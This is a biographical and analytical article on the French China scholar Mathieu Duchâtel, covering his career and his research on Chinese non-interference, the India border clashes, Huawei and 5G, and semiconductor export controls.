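# Mathieu Duchâtel: China scholar and director of international studies at Institut Montaigne

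## Training and research on China's security policy, 2004–2018

Mathieu Duchâtel is a French political scientist who studies China. He is director of international studies and resident senior fellow for Asia at Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank he joined in January 2019. Before then he wrote mostly about the Chinese military and Beijing's conduct abroad. Since then his main subject has been economic security, which means protecting a country from harm through trade, investment, technology or supply dependence. One tool for this is export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods, software or know-how abroad. His earlier work also dealt with economic interests, but they were China's, such as oil fields, ports and workers in countries where Beijing had few means of protecting them.

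### Training and posts

Duchâtel earned a master's degree and a doctorate in political science at Sciences Po in Paris, and a second master's, in East Asian studies, at National Chengchi University in Taipei. He also studied at Fudan University in Shanghai. His published biographies leave out the subject of his thesis. According to Institut Montaigne's *Mathieu Duchâtel* page, he has spent a total of nine years in Shanghai, Taipei and Beijing.

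His first research post, from 2004, was in Taipei for Asia Centre, a French research institute. He then moved to its Paris office. Institut Montaigne and ChinaFile's *Mathieu Duchâtel* give the year as 2007, while The Org's *Mathieu Duchâtel* gives September 2006 and also lists him as chief editor of Asia Centre's *China Analysis*. Diploweb lists articles he wrote in those years on terrorism in China's relations with Pakistan and, with Alexandre Sheldon Duplaix, on Europe and the modernisation of the Chinese navy. He later returned to both subjects.

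In July 2011 Duchâtel joined the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies conflict and armaments, as its representative in Beijing. He became head of its China and Global Security Project in October 2012. SIPRI says the job included building research cooperation with Chinese institutions. For example, he and the president of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations opened a conference that included sessions on foreign oil companies in the two Sudans and on managing risk in Africa. In November 2015 he moved to the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, as deputy director of its Asia and China programme. He worked from its Paris office until the end of 2018.

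### The slow shift away from non-interference

The fullest statement of his argument from the Beijing years is a policy paper he wrote with two SIPRI colleagues. In *Protecting China's Overseas Interests*, Duchâtel, Bräuner and Zhou (2014) asked whether China could keep to its stated principle of non-interference in other states' internal affairs now that its companies and citizens were spread across the world. Prime Minister Zhou Enlai had introduced the principle in 1953 as one of the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, and it is in the preamble to the 1982 constitution. It gave Beijing an answer to foreign criticism of its political system and territorial claims. It also helped Chinese firms in developing countries, whose governments often disliked the conditions Western states attached to aid and trade.

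Beijing never defined interference precisely. It clearly ruled out giving arms or political support to opposition groups, and backing military intervention without both a UN mandate and an invitation from the country concerned. Its position was less clear on many actions that fell between these limits and everyday diplomacy. Duchâtel and his co-authors argued that China was gradually taking more of these actions while continuing to affirm the principle of non-interference. The shift in their subtitle therefore refers to China's practice, and they expected the doctrine to survive.

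They thought the main pressure came from the growing number of Chinese citizens abroad. The number travelling abroad rose from 280,000 in 1982 to more than 98 million in 2013, and most Chinese estimates put the number living abroad at about 5 million. Many worked in unstable places, partly because Chinese oil companies had entered the international business late and took on areas that competitors had avoided or abandoned. In 2004 attackers killed 14 Chinese nationals in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the foreign ministry set up a department that year to coordinate its response to terrorism against citizens overseas. When consulates failed to help, Chinese internet users complained loudly. President Hu Jintao made the protection of nationals a foreign policy priority in his report to the 2012 party congress, and the 2013 defence white paper gave the armed forces part of the task. Staffing did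 not keep up. The ministry counted more than 35,000 consular cases in 2013, but its Centre for Consular Protection had fewer than 15 permanent staff.

Sudan is their main example of Chinese assets drawing Beijing into a conflict abroad. China at first treated the war in Darfur as an internal Sudanese affair. "Business is business," a deputy foreign minister told an interviewer. Later China appointed a special envoy, helped persuade Khartoum to accept UN-led peacekeepers and sent 315 military engineers. Duchâtel and his colleagues give two reasons for the change: rebels attacked Chinese-run oil fields in October and December 2007, and campaigners abroad were calling for a boycott of the 2008 Beijing Olympics. The boycott campaign seems the likelier trigger, because Hu had reportedly raised the peacekeeping mission while in Khartoum in February 2007, eight months before the first attack. When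 civil war broke out in South Sudan in December 2013, Beijing moved faster. Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for a ceasefire and within weeks was meeting both sides in Addis Ababa, while Chinese oil companies pulled out about 400 workers. The three researchers still judged this diplomacy reactive, an effort to limit damage after the fighting had spread.

They argued that protecting its citizens was much more likely than protecting oil to push China towards intervention. The kidnapping or murder of a worker stirred the public in a way that damage to a pipeline did not. They counted only ten direct attacks on Chinese oil and gas interests abroad between 2004 and 2014, most of them small. The oil companies were secretive, and both they and the government treated losses as a matter of risk management and insurance. For instance, the state insurer Sinosure had paid out roughly 500 million yuan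 for losses in Libya by November 2011, mostly to construction firms.

Much of the evidence comes from interviews with officials and experts in Beijing, Shanghai, Urumqi and Central Asia between 2012 and early 2014. The interviewees are anonymous, so readers cannot check how representative they were. The interviews and Chinese-language articles are strongest on the debate among Chinese specialists. Most still defended non-interference, some because they thought dropping it would invite meddling in China's own affairs. A few looked for ways to do more abroad without abandoning the principle. Zhao Huasheng of Fudan University proposed "constructive involvement" after the 2010 violence in Kyrgyzstan, where he thought China had benefited from other countries' efforts to restore calm while contributing little itself. Wang Yizhou of Peking University proposed "creative involvement", which would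 allow mediation and peacekeeping if the parties consented and the UN and regional organisations supported it. Duchâtel and his co-authors pointed out that neither proposal set criteria for when China should get involved or when it should leave.

### Libya, 2011

The evacuation from Libya shows the pressure in practice. As the revolt against Muammar Gaddafi became a civil war in early 2011, China evacuated 35,860 of its nationals. Only 6,000 were on the foreign ministry's records, so the embassy had to ask state-owned companies how many people they had in the country and where. Some evacuees had no valid passport, and several European states refused to let them cross their territory, so the ministry issued 5,000 emergency travel documents and negotiated visa-free transit through Malta for some of the others.

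The leadership set up a task force under Zhang Dejiang, a vice-premier and Politburo member, because no standing body could direct the ministries, the military and the state companies together. The foreign ministry's consular department could not have given orders to the armed forces. The People's Liberation Army took part in an evacuation of civilians for the first time. The frigate *Xuzhou* left its anti-piracy patrol in the Gulf of Aden to watch the Libyan coast, and escorted at least one ferry out to sea. The air force sent four Il-76 military transport planes to Sabha in the south because they could land on short runways. Defence attachés took up positions along the border and on the ferries.

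Duchâtel and colleagues thought that none of this breached non-interference, because China had acted with the consent of the states involved. For Libya itself, they inferred that consent, since the Chinese defence ministry never said whether it had asked permission to enter Libyan airspace. They considered approval almost certain because the operation was over by 17 March, when the UN Security Council voted for a no-fly zone. But the timing shows only that no UN ban prevented the flights. Zhang said that neither the government nor the opposition had opposed them, which does not mean that Tripoli had agreed. His mention of the opposition is also revealing, because China had by long custom dealt only with governments.

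The scale was also new. Between 2006 and 2010, China had flown home a total of about 6,000 people from crises. The 2014 paper gives a total of 48,000 for 2011, when China also evacuated citizens from Egypt and Japan, though the country figures in its table add up to 46,960. In 2012, Beijing adopted regulations that require firms sending workers abroad to report their activities to the consular authorities and deposit at least 3 million yuan towards the cost of emergencies.

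The war in Libya also hardened Beijing's views on intervention by other countries. China had let the no-fly zone resolution pass by abstaining. NATO's campaign then helped to bring down Gaddafi, and Chinese academics came to regard the abstention as a mistake. By May 2014 China had joined Russia in four vetoes on Syria. Libya therefore left Beijing more willing to act for its own citizens abroad, but also more determined to stop Western governments from intervening on behalf of other countries' citizens. The phrase "slow shift" describes the first change better than the second.

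### *China's Strong Arm* and the test of later events

Duchâtel developed the argument into a book, *China's Strong Arm*, with Jonas Parello-Plesner, a Danish diplomat who had worked at ECFR. According to SIPRI (2015), it was launched at the Shangri-La Dialogue, the annual security conference in Singapore. They argued that China had become more interventionist through a series of adjustments to events, without a grand strategy. State-owned companies took large risks in dangerous places and drew the state in, while the Chinese public called for the rescue of compatriots, by military means if necessary.

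In one of their cases, a gang killed 13 Chinese sailors on the Mekong in Thailand in October 2011. China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police, led negotiations for joint patrols with Myanmar, Laos and Thailand, and 14 patrols had taken place by September 2013. The ministry also secured the extradition from Laos of the chief suspect, the drug lord Naw Kham, and a court in Yunnan sentenced him to death. The head of the ministry's anti-narcotics bureau later revealed that his unit had considered killing Naw Kham with a drone strike in Myanmar. The episode supports both halves of the thesis, since officials considered an option with no precedent in Chinese policy but then chose one based on agreements with neighbouring governments.

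Parello-Plesner and Duchâtel (2015) went further in an article published that June. They thought that if internal strife broke out in Angola, home to more than 200,000 Chinese nationals, China might suddenly be the permanent member of the Security Council pressing for an international response. They wrote that the pull of such interests "will define Chinese foreign policy in coming years". The more cautious 2014 paper described a dramatic turn to intervention, including unilateral deployments in hostile places, as highly unlikely in the short to medium term, but did not rule it out. It also allowed that China might keep strictly to non-interference. The forecast was prudent, but few outcomes could have contradicted it.

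The first years went broadly as the paper had suggested. Eric Olander and Cobus van Staden noted on ChinaFile that China began sending combat-ready infantry to Mali and South Sudan from around 2014, a change in its military engagement in Africa. In 2015 it sent a combat battalion to the UN mission in South Sudan. Because the soldiers served under the UN, Beijing could describe their deployment as consistent with its principle. But Chinese companies also have very large oil interests in South Sudan, which fits poorly with the claim that oil would matter much less than citizens. The oil fields employed Chinese workers too, so the two motives cannot be separated in this case.

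The 2014 paper was too cautious about the prospect of Chinese military bases overseas. It listed several obstacles, including a shortage of reliable host countries and Beijing's worry about feeding talk of a "China threat". By June 2019, Duchâtel was writing for Institut Montaigne about whether China's naval base in Djibouti would grow into a global network.

Duchâtel and his SIPRI colleagues had concluded that interests, rather than ideas or institutional considerations, drove the change in policy. Wuthnow (2022), in *Protecting China's Interests Overseas*, a contribution to a roundtable on a later book by Andrea Ghiselli, recalled a Chinese officer saying that the army had mixed feelings at best about guarding projects of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Such missions distracted the ground forces from preparing for regional wars, and they made a weaker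 case for new equipment than a crisis in Korea would. One officer's remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that the interest-driven account overlooks the interests of the services that would have to do the protecting. Ghiselli's main finding fits Duchâtel's conclusion better. According to a summary by Wavell Room, a British defence site, Ghiselli holds that Beijing puts economic interests ahead of military ones, so its military presence abroad follows its trade.

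### North Korea and the maritime Silk Road

North Korea was Duchâtel's other regular subject in these years. In December 2013, he and Phillip Schell published a SIPRI paper on China's mix of economic engagement and nuclear disarmament there. In an article listed on his Jamestown Foundation page, he described a "tactical pause" in that engagement. In his reading, Beijing had slowed its economic dealings with Pyongyang without giving up the policy. He also reported that Chinese experts disagreed about when North Korea would next test a nuclear device. He returned to the subject in 2017 with a study of North Korea's nuclear doctrine.

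At ECFR, Duchâtel turned to what Chinese expansion meant for Europe. In *Blue China*, Duchâtel and Sheldon Duplaix (2018) examined the Maritime Silk Road, the maritime half of the Belt and Road. They agreed with most Western observers that it was about power and influence, but thought Europeans were overlooking the "blue economy" of shipping, shipbuilding and other marine industries, which already made up 10 percent of China's GDP. In *Navigating China's Maritime Silk Road*, Shinn (2018) summarised their view that economics was the main driver and naval power a further aim, visible in the growing number of Chinese navy port calls around the Indian Ocean and Africa. The South China Morning Post, in *Will China listen to EU on infrastructure plan's perceived pitfalls*, cited the study to counter the belief that a military agenda lay behind China's port purchases. According to this account,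 Chinese conglomerates bought into ports because managing them was steadier and more profitable than running ships.

This follows the reasoning of *China's Strong Arm*, in which companies move first for commercial reasons and strategic consequences come later, but here Europe rather than Beijing has to respond. Duchâtel and Sheldon Duplaix recommended EU-wide investment screening, clear limits on engagement with the Chinese navy, and a larger European contribution to the strategic balance in the Indo-Pacific. They also saw room for cooperation in the blue economy and in some maritime security missions.

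In April 2018, Duchâtel and Sheldon Duplaix wrote that nothing had yet forced Europe to choose between China and a US-led coalition, but they warned that it would have to, perhaps at a time it did not choose. Six months later, in *Europe and Changing Asian Geopolitics*, Duchâtel (2018) argued that Europe was, on balance, already joining the coalition forming to counterbalance China's global influence.

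## Institut Montaigne, China Trends and public work, 2019–2026

In January 2019, three months after that article, Duchâtel became director of the Asia Program at Institut Montaigne. The institute drafts policy proposals for France and Europe, and says it believes in open, competitive markets, social cohesion and European integration. Its publications, among them Duchâtel's *Military Options for Xi's Strategic Ambitions* (2021), carry a statement that corporations and individuals fund it and none gives more than 3% of its annual budget. The cap keeps the institute from depending on any one company, but is less of a safeguard where many companies want the same thing, as they may on trade with China. The institute's *Rapport d'activité 2020* lists that year's members, so outsiders can see who belonged.

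Duchâtel also directs the Chips Diplomacy Support Initiative (CHIPDIPLO), which provides advice on EU chip policy. According to Institut Montaigne's *Semiconductors in EU–Taiwan Relations* (2026), the EU co-funds the 18-month project and the institute coordinates it.

He became director of international studies between August 2022, when Kuo used his old title in *China and NATO's Strategic Concept*, an interview for The Diplomat, and February 2024, when the Phelan US Centre at the London School of Economics used the new one. The latest dated evidence that he holds the post is a June 2026 press release about a conference in Brussels (CHIPDIPLO, 2026).

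### How China Trends works

The Asia Program launched *China Trends* two months after Duchâtel arrived. Each issue covers one theme. Several contributors, often from other institutions, write articles on parts of it based on what Chinese officials and experts have published, and an introduction draws the articles together. On its *China Trends* page, Institut Montaigne describes the aim as "a reality check on Chinese expressions", with information about policy debates "where they exist". The institute calls the series a quarterly, but it published 25 issues between March 2019 and March 2026, slightly fewer than four a year, including only three in 2025.

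*Dealing With a Two-Faced China* (Godement, Gunter and colleagues, 2026), the 25th issue, follows the usual division of work. François Godement, a historian who advises the institute on Asia, wrote the introduction and an article on Chinese views of the EU. Jacob Gunter of MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, wrote about the trade surplus, and the Ukrainian analyst Yurii Poita covered China's position on the war in Ukraine.

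Duchâtel had no part in writing that issue. He contributes frequently to the series but is not its sole author or its editor. He wrote about an EU–China investment treaty in the first issue, and his 2019 article on Djibouti appeared in the second. Articles on European investment screening and the South China Sea followed in 2020. Institut Montaigne also credits him as an author in issues 17, 19, 20, 22 and 24, the last of which is on semiconductors. Viviana Zhu, who had come from ECFR in the same month as he did, became editor in March 2020. Pierre Pinhas, a project officer, is credited in every issue from the 17th to the 25th. His name is on none of the articles in the 25th, so his role there was presumably editorial.

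The format of *China Trends* resembles that of *China Analysis*, the Asia Centre periodical that Godement ran and that Duchâtel once edited, according to The Org. The two series share people and a method, but the institute does not mention *China Analysis* when it describes *China Trends*, and there is no sign of a formal succession.

### Issue 8 and the clashes with India

Issue 8, from February 2021, was about whether China would use more coercion in its territorial disputes. In his introduction, Duchâtel quoted Xi Jinping's calls for the armed forces to prepare for war, and took them seriously because the party was spending heavily to build a "world-class military" by 2050. But he treated military power mainly as a foreign policy tool that gives leaders more options in a crisis. He read the constant Chinese flights into Taiwan's air defence identification zone in this light, as a sign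 that Beijing meant to gradually extend its control over the sea and air south-west of the island.

The issue has three articles. Jyh-Shyang Sheu wrote about China's marines. He works at the Institute for National Defense and Security Research in Taipei, where Duchâtel had been a visiting scholar the previous September. Zhu wrote about defence cooperation with Russia, and Duchâtel about the fighting that broke out on the Himalayan border with India in May 2020. A clash there on 15 June killed 20 Indian soldiers and an unknown number of Chinese soldiers.

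Duchâtel drew on publications by nine Chinese specialists. Three worked at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which is affiliated with the Ministry of State Security and which he considered the think tank closest to decision-makers. The others worked at universities and institutes in Shanghai, Beijing, Yunnan, Chengdu and Changchun. Some of the texts were journal articles, and others were commentaries or interviews on news sites.

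Their common argument was that India had forced China to give up its usual restraint. Hu Shisheng of CICIR wrote that Indian troops had crossed the Line of Actual Control, the de facto border, 1,581 times in 2019. Duchâtel pointed out that Hu gave no source. Only Hu offered a tactical explanation for an Indian attack. He argued that India saw Chinese construction in the Galwan Valley as a threat to a new road supplying its forces further north. Liu Zongyi, in Shanghai, speculated that Indian frontline units had disobeyed orders because their officers' promotion depended on how much Chinese territory they could gradually take. Several of the nine also blamed Washington. Su Jingxiang, also of CICIR, thought India was abandoning non-alignment to become a "frontline country" in an American alliance against China.

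They disagreed about what Beijing should do next. Yang Siling, in Yunnan, told India to give up its illusions about the United States and coexist with China, because it had no other option. Ling Shengli, at the foreign ministry's university in Beijing, wanted to drag out the border dispute without conceding anything, but to play it down so that India would not move closer to Washington. Zhang Li in Chengdu, the most moderate of the nine, called for a new strategic foundation for the relationship and thought Indian non-cooperation hurt China more than it hurt India.

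They were calmer about the economic damage. India had banned 267 Chinese apps and was keeping Huawei out of its 5G networks. Hu called this selective "de-sinicisation" rather than decoupling, because India was making no obvious effort to end its reliance on Chinese materials in many sectors. Its drug industry, for example, got about 70% of its raw materials from China. Ling and a colleague in Changchun advised Chinese companies to study political risk more carefully before investing.

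Duchâtel paid as much attention to what the nine left out. None of them asked whether China might have had a reason to start the clashes, though that was the mainstream view abroad. They hardly ever mentioned the People's Liberation Army, and none gave a detailed chronology. Chinese experts had also published almost nothing for about three months after the fighting began. He inferred that they were waiting for an agreed account and that military operations were off limits. He noted that one disadvantage for Beijing was that Indian journalists and experts became the world's main source of facts about the fighting.

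This inference is convincing, because nine people at seven institutions, writing for different readers, are unlikely to have all skipped the same obvious questions by chance. Duchâtel went further in the introduction, writing that Chinese strategists had once mostly wanted to avoid provoking an international coalition against China, and that this view "no longer seems dominant". The evidence for that is weaker, since he did not compare the articles with earlier ones and Ling still worried about provoking such a coalition. Zhang was also too moderate to fit the claim, but his article is from the first 2020 issue of its journal, so he may have written it before the fighting began. If so, opinion after the clashes was narrower and more hardline than Duchâtel's summary suggests, which would support his claim.

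He also concluded that Beijing's actions followed from its view of relations with India as a whole, and were ultimately aimed at its competition with the United States. The articles cannot establish this, since by his own account none of the experts connected the operations on the ground to China's foreign policy goals. The articles show how well-placed specialists justified Chinese policy after the event, but not why the troops moved.

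The article contains a few slips, which matter more than usual because its method depends on close reading. Duchâtel placed the deadly clash of 15 June at Pangong Tso lake, but it took place in the Galwan Valley, as his own later paragraphs imply. He also attributed to Liu the line that China must be ready to shoot if India opens fire, but those words are the headline of the piece he cited for another expert, Lin Minwang.

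### Reading published texts under censorship

Duchâtel relied heavily on anonymous interviews for his 2014 paper on non-interference. The sources in *China Trends* have names, titles and dates, and anyone who reads Chinese can check them. The drawback is that Chinese authorities decide what these sources may publish. The seventh issue, *The Shrinking Margins for Debate*, addressed this problem.

Agreement among such authors is therefore weak evidence of what they believe, since those who disagree may have kept quiet or failed to get into print, but it is better evidence of the official line. Outsiders learn more from open disagreement. When Yang and Ling give Beijing different advice about India, experts are evidently still allowed to argue about the question, and perhaps the leadership has not settled it. Even then, an author may take a hard line in print to warn foreign readers.

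Omissions are useful only to a reader who already knows what is missing. Duchâtel could see what the Chinese articles left out because the Indian press carried many reports, some of them contradictory, about the same events. An outsider might not notice omissions on a subject that only Chinese sources cover.

For this reason, the best articles in the series also use other evidence. In issue 8, Zhu reported that Chinese experts were confident about military cooperation with Russia, but her examples of friction over jet engines came from a Taiwanese military expert and a Hong Kong newspaper. In issue 25, Poita compared Chinese writing on Ukraine with what Chinese officials and analysts had said in semi-official and unofficial meetings. He concluded that Beijing appeared to favour a Russian victory despite its talk of neutrality. Godement described the language used with the Ukrainians in those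 meetings as "brutal". Duchâtel used such contacts less in his India article, mentioning only that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had often blamed the Indian commander, as Hu did.

### NATO, parliament and the G7

Duchâtel has himself put evidence from military deployments above texts. In the August 2022 interview, he told Kuo that analysts who watched Russian deployments around Ukraine had predicted the invasion far better than historians, diplomats or political scientists. By that standard, his India article lacked the most important evidence. He wanted Europeans to watch China's military in the same way. He said the EU could not produce a shared picture of Chinese military equipment, force structure and deployments, and that NATO could help, as it had during the Cold War. Governments would need that picture to stop transfers of civilian technology with military uses.

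The interview was about NATO's new Strategic Concept, which described China as posing "systemic challenges" but did not call it a threat. Duchâtel thought this was right. He wanted the alliance to concentrate on deterring Russia and making its own members more resilient, while countries such as France and Britain kept a limited military role in the Indo-Pacific. He also approved of the allies' distinction between Russia and China. He thought that Western policy had done much to push the two together, and that leaders who tried to separate them had wrongly assumed Moscow would refuse to be the junior partner.

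He thought Russia was more likely to exploit a war over Taiwan than China was to exploit the war in Ukraine, though he allowed that a war lasting years might give China an opening. He also thought it was somewhat unclear whether a Chinese attack on American bases in the Pacific would trigger NATO's collective defence clause. The wording he quoted covers attacks "in Europe or North America", so the doubt seems more political than legal.

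French members of parliament consulted him for a report on French and European strategy towards China, which the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, released in February 2022. He took part in a round table on strategic and defence issues with Frédéric Mauro and Marc Julienne, researchers at two other Paris institutes. The report's annex lists the participants but not what each of them said. The rapporteurs heard more than 80 people. One rapporteur, Bérengère Poletti, complained that the foreign ministry had four desk officers working on China, against 15 in Germany and 47 in Britain, which may partly explain why parliament turned to think tanks.

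His later appearances have mostly concerned economic security. In February 2024 he spoke to the Phelan US Centre about convergence between the EU and the United States, and in March he joined a panel on the EU's economic security strategy at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. At the trade fair SEMICON Europa, he compared semiconductors with coal and steel, the industries with which European integration began in the 1950s (Duchâtel, 2025, in *CHIPDIPLO*).

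Duchâtel used France's G7 presidency in 2026 to argue for a common approach to China. In *Economic Security and Supply-Chain Resilience*, Dellatte and Duchâtel (2026) wrote that Chinese industrial, trade and technology policies were "the main problem that economic security seeks to address". They considered the G7 the most promising forum for cooperation, largely thanks to Japan, despite poor relations between Europe and Washington. To reduce members' exposure to China, they recommended joint industrial projects covering mining, processing, finance and guaranteed purchases.

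He discussed the paper on a podcast shortly before the leaders met at Évian in June. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The G7's Overriding Goal*, he thought the allies clearly agreed that China was behind many of their economic security problems, and the recent US–China summit had not changed his mind. The allies still differed over how openly to name China and how much authority to give any joint mechanism.

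The summit's results only partly supported his argument. Ifri, a French international relations institute, counted nine joint statements and found substantial commitments on economic security. It also noted that Donald Trump had become much more accommodating towards Beijing since meeting Xi in May, and had even suggested that arms sales to Taiwan could be a bargaining chip. The European Policy Centre's *The future of EU economic security lies beyond the G7* welcomed the promises on critical minerals, but pointed out that the leaders had not agreed on a common position on Chinese overcapacity, one of the industrial problems on which Duchâtel had based his case for the G7. The centre thought Pax Silica, a broader US-led group, might be a better place to coordinate export controls.

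## Huawei, 5G and China's semiconductor industry, 2019–2022

Duchâtel began working on technology because of the dispute over Huawei, a Chinese maker of network equipment and smartphones. In 2019 European governments were preparing for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, and the Trump administration was pressing them to exclude the company. Duchâtel and Godement wrote a note on the question within six months of Duchâtel's arrival at the institute. This work led him to study semiconductors, because the American measure that hurt Huawei most was cutting off its supply of foreign chips.

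### Huawei as a question of trust

Institut Montaigne's *Europe and 5G* (2019) treats 5G as critical infrastructure. Factories, hospitals and driverless cars would depend on it, so an attacker could steal data or shut down whole services. Duchâtel and Godement thought the European debate about Huawei's security focused on the wrong question. They found no public evidence that the company had installed back doors (hidden ways into its equipment) for Chinese intelligence. The closest case was at the African Union in Addis Ababa, where Huawei had supplied almost all the computer systems. Every night from 2012 to 2017, the organisation's data went to an unknown server in Shanghai. Duchâtel and Godement thought it inconceivable that Huawei had failed to notice for five years. British inspectors had also found several hundred vulnerabilities in Huawei's software, though careless engineering could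 explain those.

Duchâtel and Godement based their case on Chinese politics. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to help the intelligence services. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he would disobey such an order, but they thought no Chinese company could refuse the party-state without serious consequences, whatever the law said. They also doubted Huawei's claim that its employees owned it. A trade union committee held 99% of the parent company, and Chinese trade unions answer to the party.

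This argument is harder to rebut than the one about back doors. But Huawei could do nothing to address it, because it is a judgement about China's political system and applies equally to any other Chinese supplier.

Europe had alternatives to Huawei. Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland together held 49% of the world market for earlier generations of network equipment, against 31% for Huawei. However, many in the industry considered Huawei the cheapest, and it already had 5G partnerships with 14 European operators. Each country auctioned its own frequencies and set its own security rules, so Europe had no common response.

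The note advised governments to keep Huawei out of risky infrastructure and never to rely on a single supplier, but it did not recommend a general ban. It recommended that Europe add other non-European suppliers if Ericsson and Nokia could not meet demand, and it allowed for keeping Huawei in some cases to encourage competition. It also called for better-trained security staff, shared practices and support for European manufacturers. It did not specify which parts of a network were too risky for Huawei, although governments were arguing about this.

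### What European states did about Huawei

France moved first, with a law requiring operators to get prior authorisation for equipment. *Europeans Struggle to Mitigate 5G Risks* (Duchâtel and Godement, 2020) pointed out that the law left officials a lot of leeway. In January 2020, Britain decided to exclude Huawei from the core of its networks and cap its share of the rest, but in July it ordered operators to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by 2027. Sweden excluded the company in October.

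Duchâtel later wrote that Britain and Sweden acted against Huawei because American sanctions had cast doubt on the company's ability to build and maintain a network. That is true of Britain, but the Swedish regulator relied on security assessments from the armed forces and the security service.

Other countries took much longer. Germany reached an agreement with its operators only in July 2024. The operators agreed to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, and to replace the Chinese software that manages the rest by the end of 2029. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would force operators across the EU to phase out high-risk suppliers. The law still needed approval from member states and the European Parliament. Most of Europe had therefore moved towards the note's position, but the fragmentation criticised in the note had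 lasted another seven years.

### How chips are made and where China was weak

Engineers design chips with specialised software called electronic design automation (EDA). A factory, or foundry, then builds the circuits on a silicon wafer, using lithography machines that project the pattern onto the wafer with light. Another company usually cuts up the wafer, then tests and packages the chips. Some companies, such as Intel and Samsung, do all of this themselves. Others, such as Nvidia and Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, only design chips and pay a foundry to make them. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan.

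The chip industry names each generation of manufacturing process, or node, by a figure in nanometres. The figure has long been little more than a label, though Duchâtel describes it as the space between transistors. A smaller number means more transistors fit in the same area. In 2021 the advanced nodes were 7 and 5 nanometres, used for chips in high-end smartphones and data centres. Cars, weapons and power grids mostly used chips made on mature nodes of 28 nanometres and above.

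A few companies control some of these steps, so a government with power over those companies can cut off everyone else. Duchâtel examined these chokepoints in *The Weak Links in China's Drive for Semiconductors* (2021). China imported $304 billion worth of chips in 2019, more than it spent on foreign oil. Factories in China made only 15.7% of the chips the country used, although the government's Made in China 2025 plan called for 40% by 2020 and 70% by 2025. That figure overstates Chinese self-reliance, since three of the four largest chip manufacturers in China were foreign.

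Duchâtel found foreign dependence at every step, but singled out two chokepoints:

- **Design software.** Three American companies and Siemens EDA, a German-owned company whose technology was mostly American, had 90% of the world market. Chinese companies had 10% of their own domestic market in 2018. The leading one, Empyrean, could meet about a third of the Chinese industry's needs. About 1,500 Chinese nationals worked as EDA developers, but fewer than 300 of them worked for Chinese companies.
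- **Lithography.** Only ASML of the Netherlands made extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns and cost about $250 million each. China's best manufacturer was producing machines for the 90-nanometre node and hoped to deliver its first for 28 nanometres in 2021 or 2022.

These gaps held back SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC started making 14-nanometre chips in 2019, six years after TSMC and Samsung, and earned only 1.3% of its revenue from them in early 2020. China was strongest in packaging, which adds less value. It also had good chip designers, especially at HiSilicon, but they depended on foreign software and TSMC's factories.

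China's semiconductor industry was shorter of skilled people than of money. Industry leaders put total public funding at about $150 billion by 2020, and Duchâtel thought much of it had been wasted. For example, a company in Wuhan spent more than $2.1 billion on a plan to make 3-nanometre chips, then collapsed before it had finished acquiring the land. He added that waste in some projects did not mean that all of them would fail. A Chinese ministry estimated in 2018 that the industry was short of 200,000 to 300,000 workers, and hiring more than 3,000 engineers from Taiwan had not closed the gap.

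One of Duchâtel's funding figures looks wrong. He wrote that the main state investment fund, the Big Fund, raised $51 billion in its first round. But he also reported that 50 billion yuan was 47.8% of its investments, which implies a total of about 105 billion yuan, or roughly $15 billion. A paper he published in March 2022 gives $20 billion for the round, which is much more plausible.

### How Washington used the chokepoints

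In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign companies and people that American firms may not supply without a licence. Duchâtel called this first measure "harsh but not excessively brutal", because Washington kept renewing a 90-day exemption for existing business.

The decisive step came in May 2020, when the department also required foreign factories that used American software or equipment to get a licence to make Huawei's chips. TSMC relied on American tools, so it stopped taking Huawei's orders and ended shipments that September. HiSilicon could still design a 7-nanometre processor but no longer had anyone to make it. The rule also affected the main chip in Huawei's 5G base stations, so Britain began to doubt that the company could keep a network running. In August the department closed the remaining loopholes and ended the exemption.

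Washington also targeted SMIC. In early 2019 it pressed the Dutch government to refuse ASML a licence to sell SMIC an EUV machine, and the application was still pending two years later. Duchâtel inferred that the United States wanted to keep Chinese foundries from reaching 7 nanometres, although he said no official had stated this clearly. The Commerce Department had come close in December 2020, when it put SMIC on the Entity List and said it would by default refuse licences for equipment needed specifically for chips at 10 nanometres or below.

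He expected these controls to matter more than anything Beijing could do. He concluded that China's plans were too ambitious and that its progress at advanced nodes would depend largely on decisions by the United States and its allies.

### Advice to Europe

In the 2021 paper, Duchâtel advised Europe to build on its existing strengths and "nurture the dependence of other players on European products". He therefore recommended public money for EUV lithography, design software and car chips, and more for research. He also called for tighter controls on sales to Chinese military users and an agreement with the Biden administration on technology transfer. European companies suspected that American controls were partly designed to help their American competitors, and he thought this suspicion would keep damaging the alliance. ASML and Siemens EDA were among the companies he thanked for their help,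 and Siemens was a corporate member of the institute. These ties are relevant when assessing his recommendation to support their products, though the case for supporting ASML is strong regardless.

He was less sure about an advanced foundry in Europe. It would cost at least $12 billion, and most of its customers would be in the United States and East Asia. He proposed a conference to examine the options.

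He also assured Europeans that controls would not ruin their business in China, because the car industry was "a guarantee of stability". That now looks mistaken. In October 2025, Beijing blocked exports from the Chinese plant of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands, after the Dutch government intervened at the company. European carmakers soon warned of production stoppages.

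In March 2022 he published two more papers, which Institut Montaigne (2022) presented as the "promote" and "protect" sides of European policy. The first, *Semiconductors in Europe* (Duchâtel, 2022), examined the European Commission's proposed Chips Act. The Commission wanted Europe's share of world chip production to reach 20% by 2030, up from less than 10%. World output was expected to double by then, so Europe would have to quadruple its own, which Duchâtel thought unlikely.

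He also estimated that only €6.4 to €7.2 billion of the headline €43 billion would come from the EU budget, and that the rest would have to come from national governments and private investors. Although rough, the estimate was enough to show that the EU had little of its own money to spend. For one budget line without a breakdown, he assumed that chips would get between 1.5% and 4%, as in other programmes.

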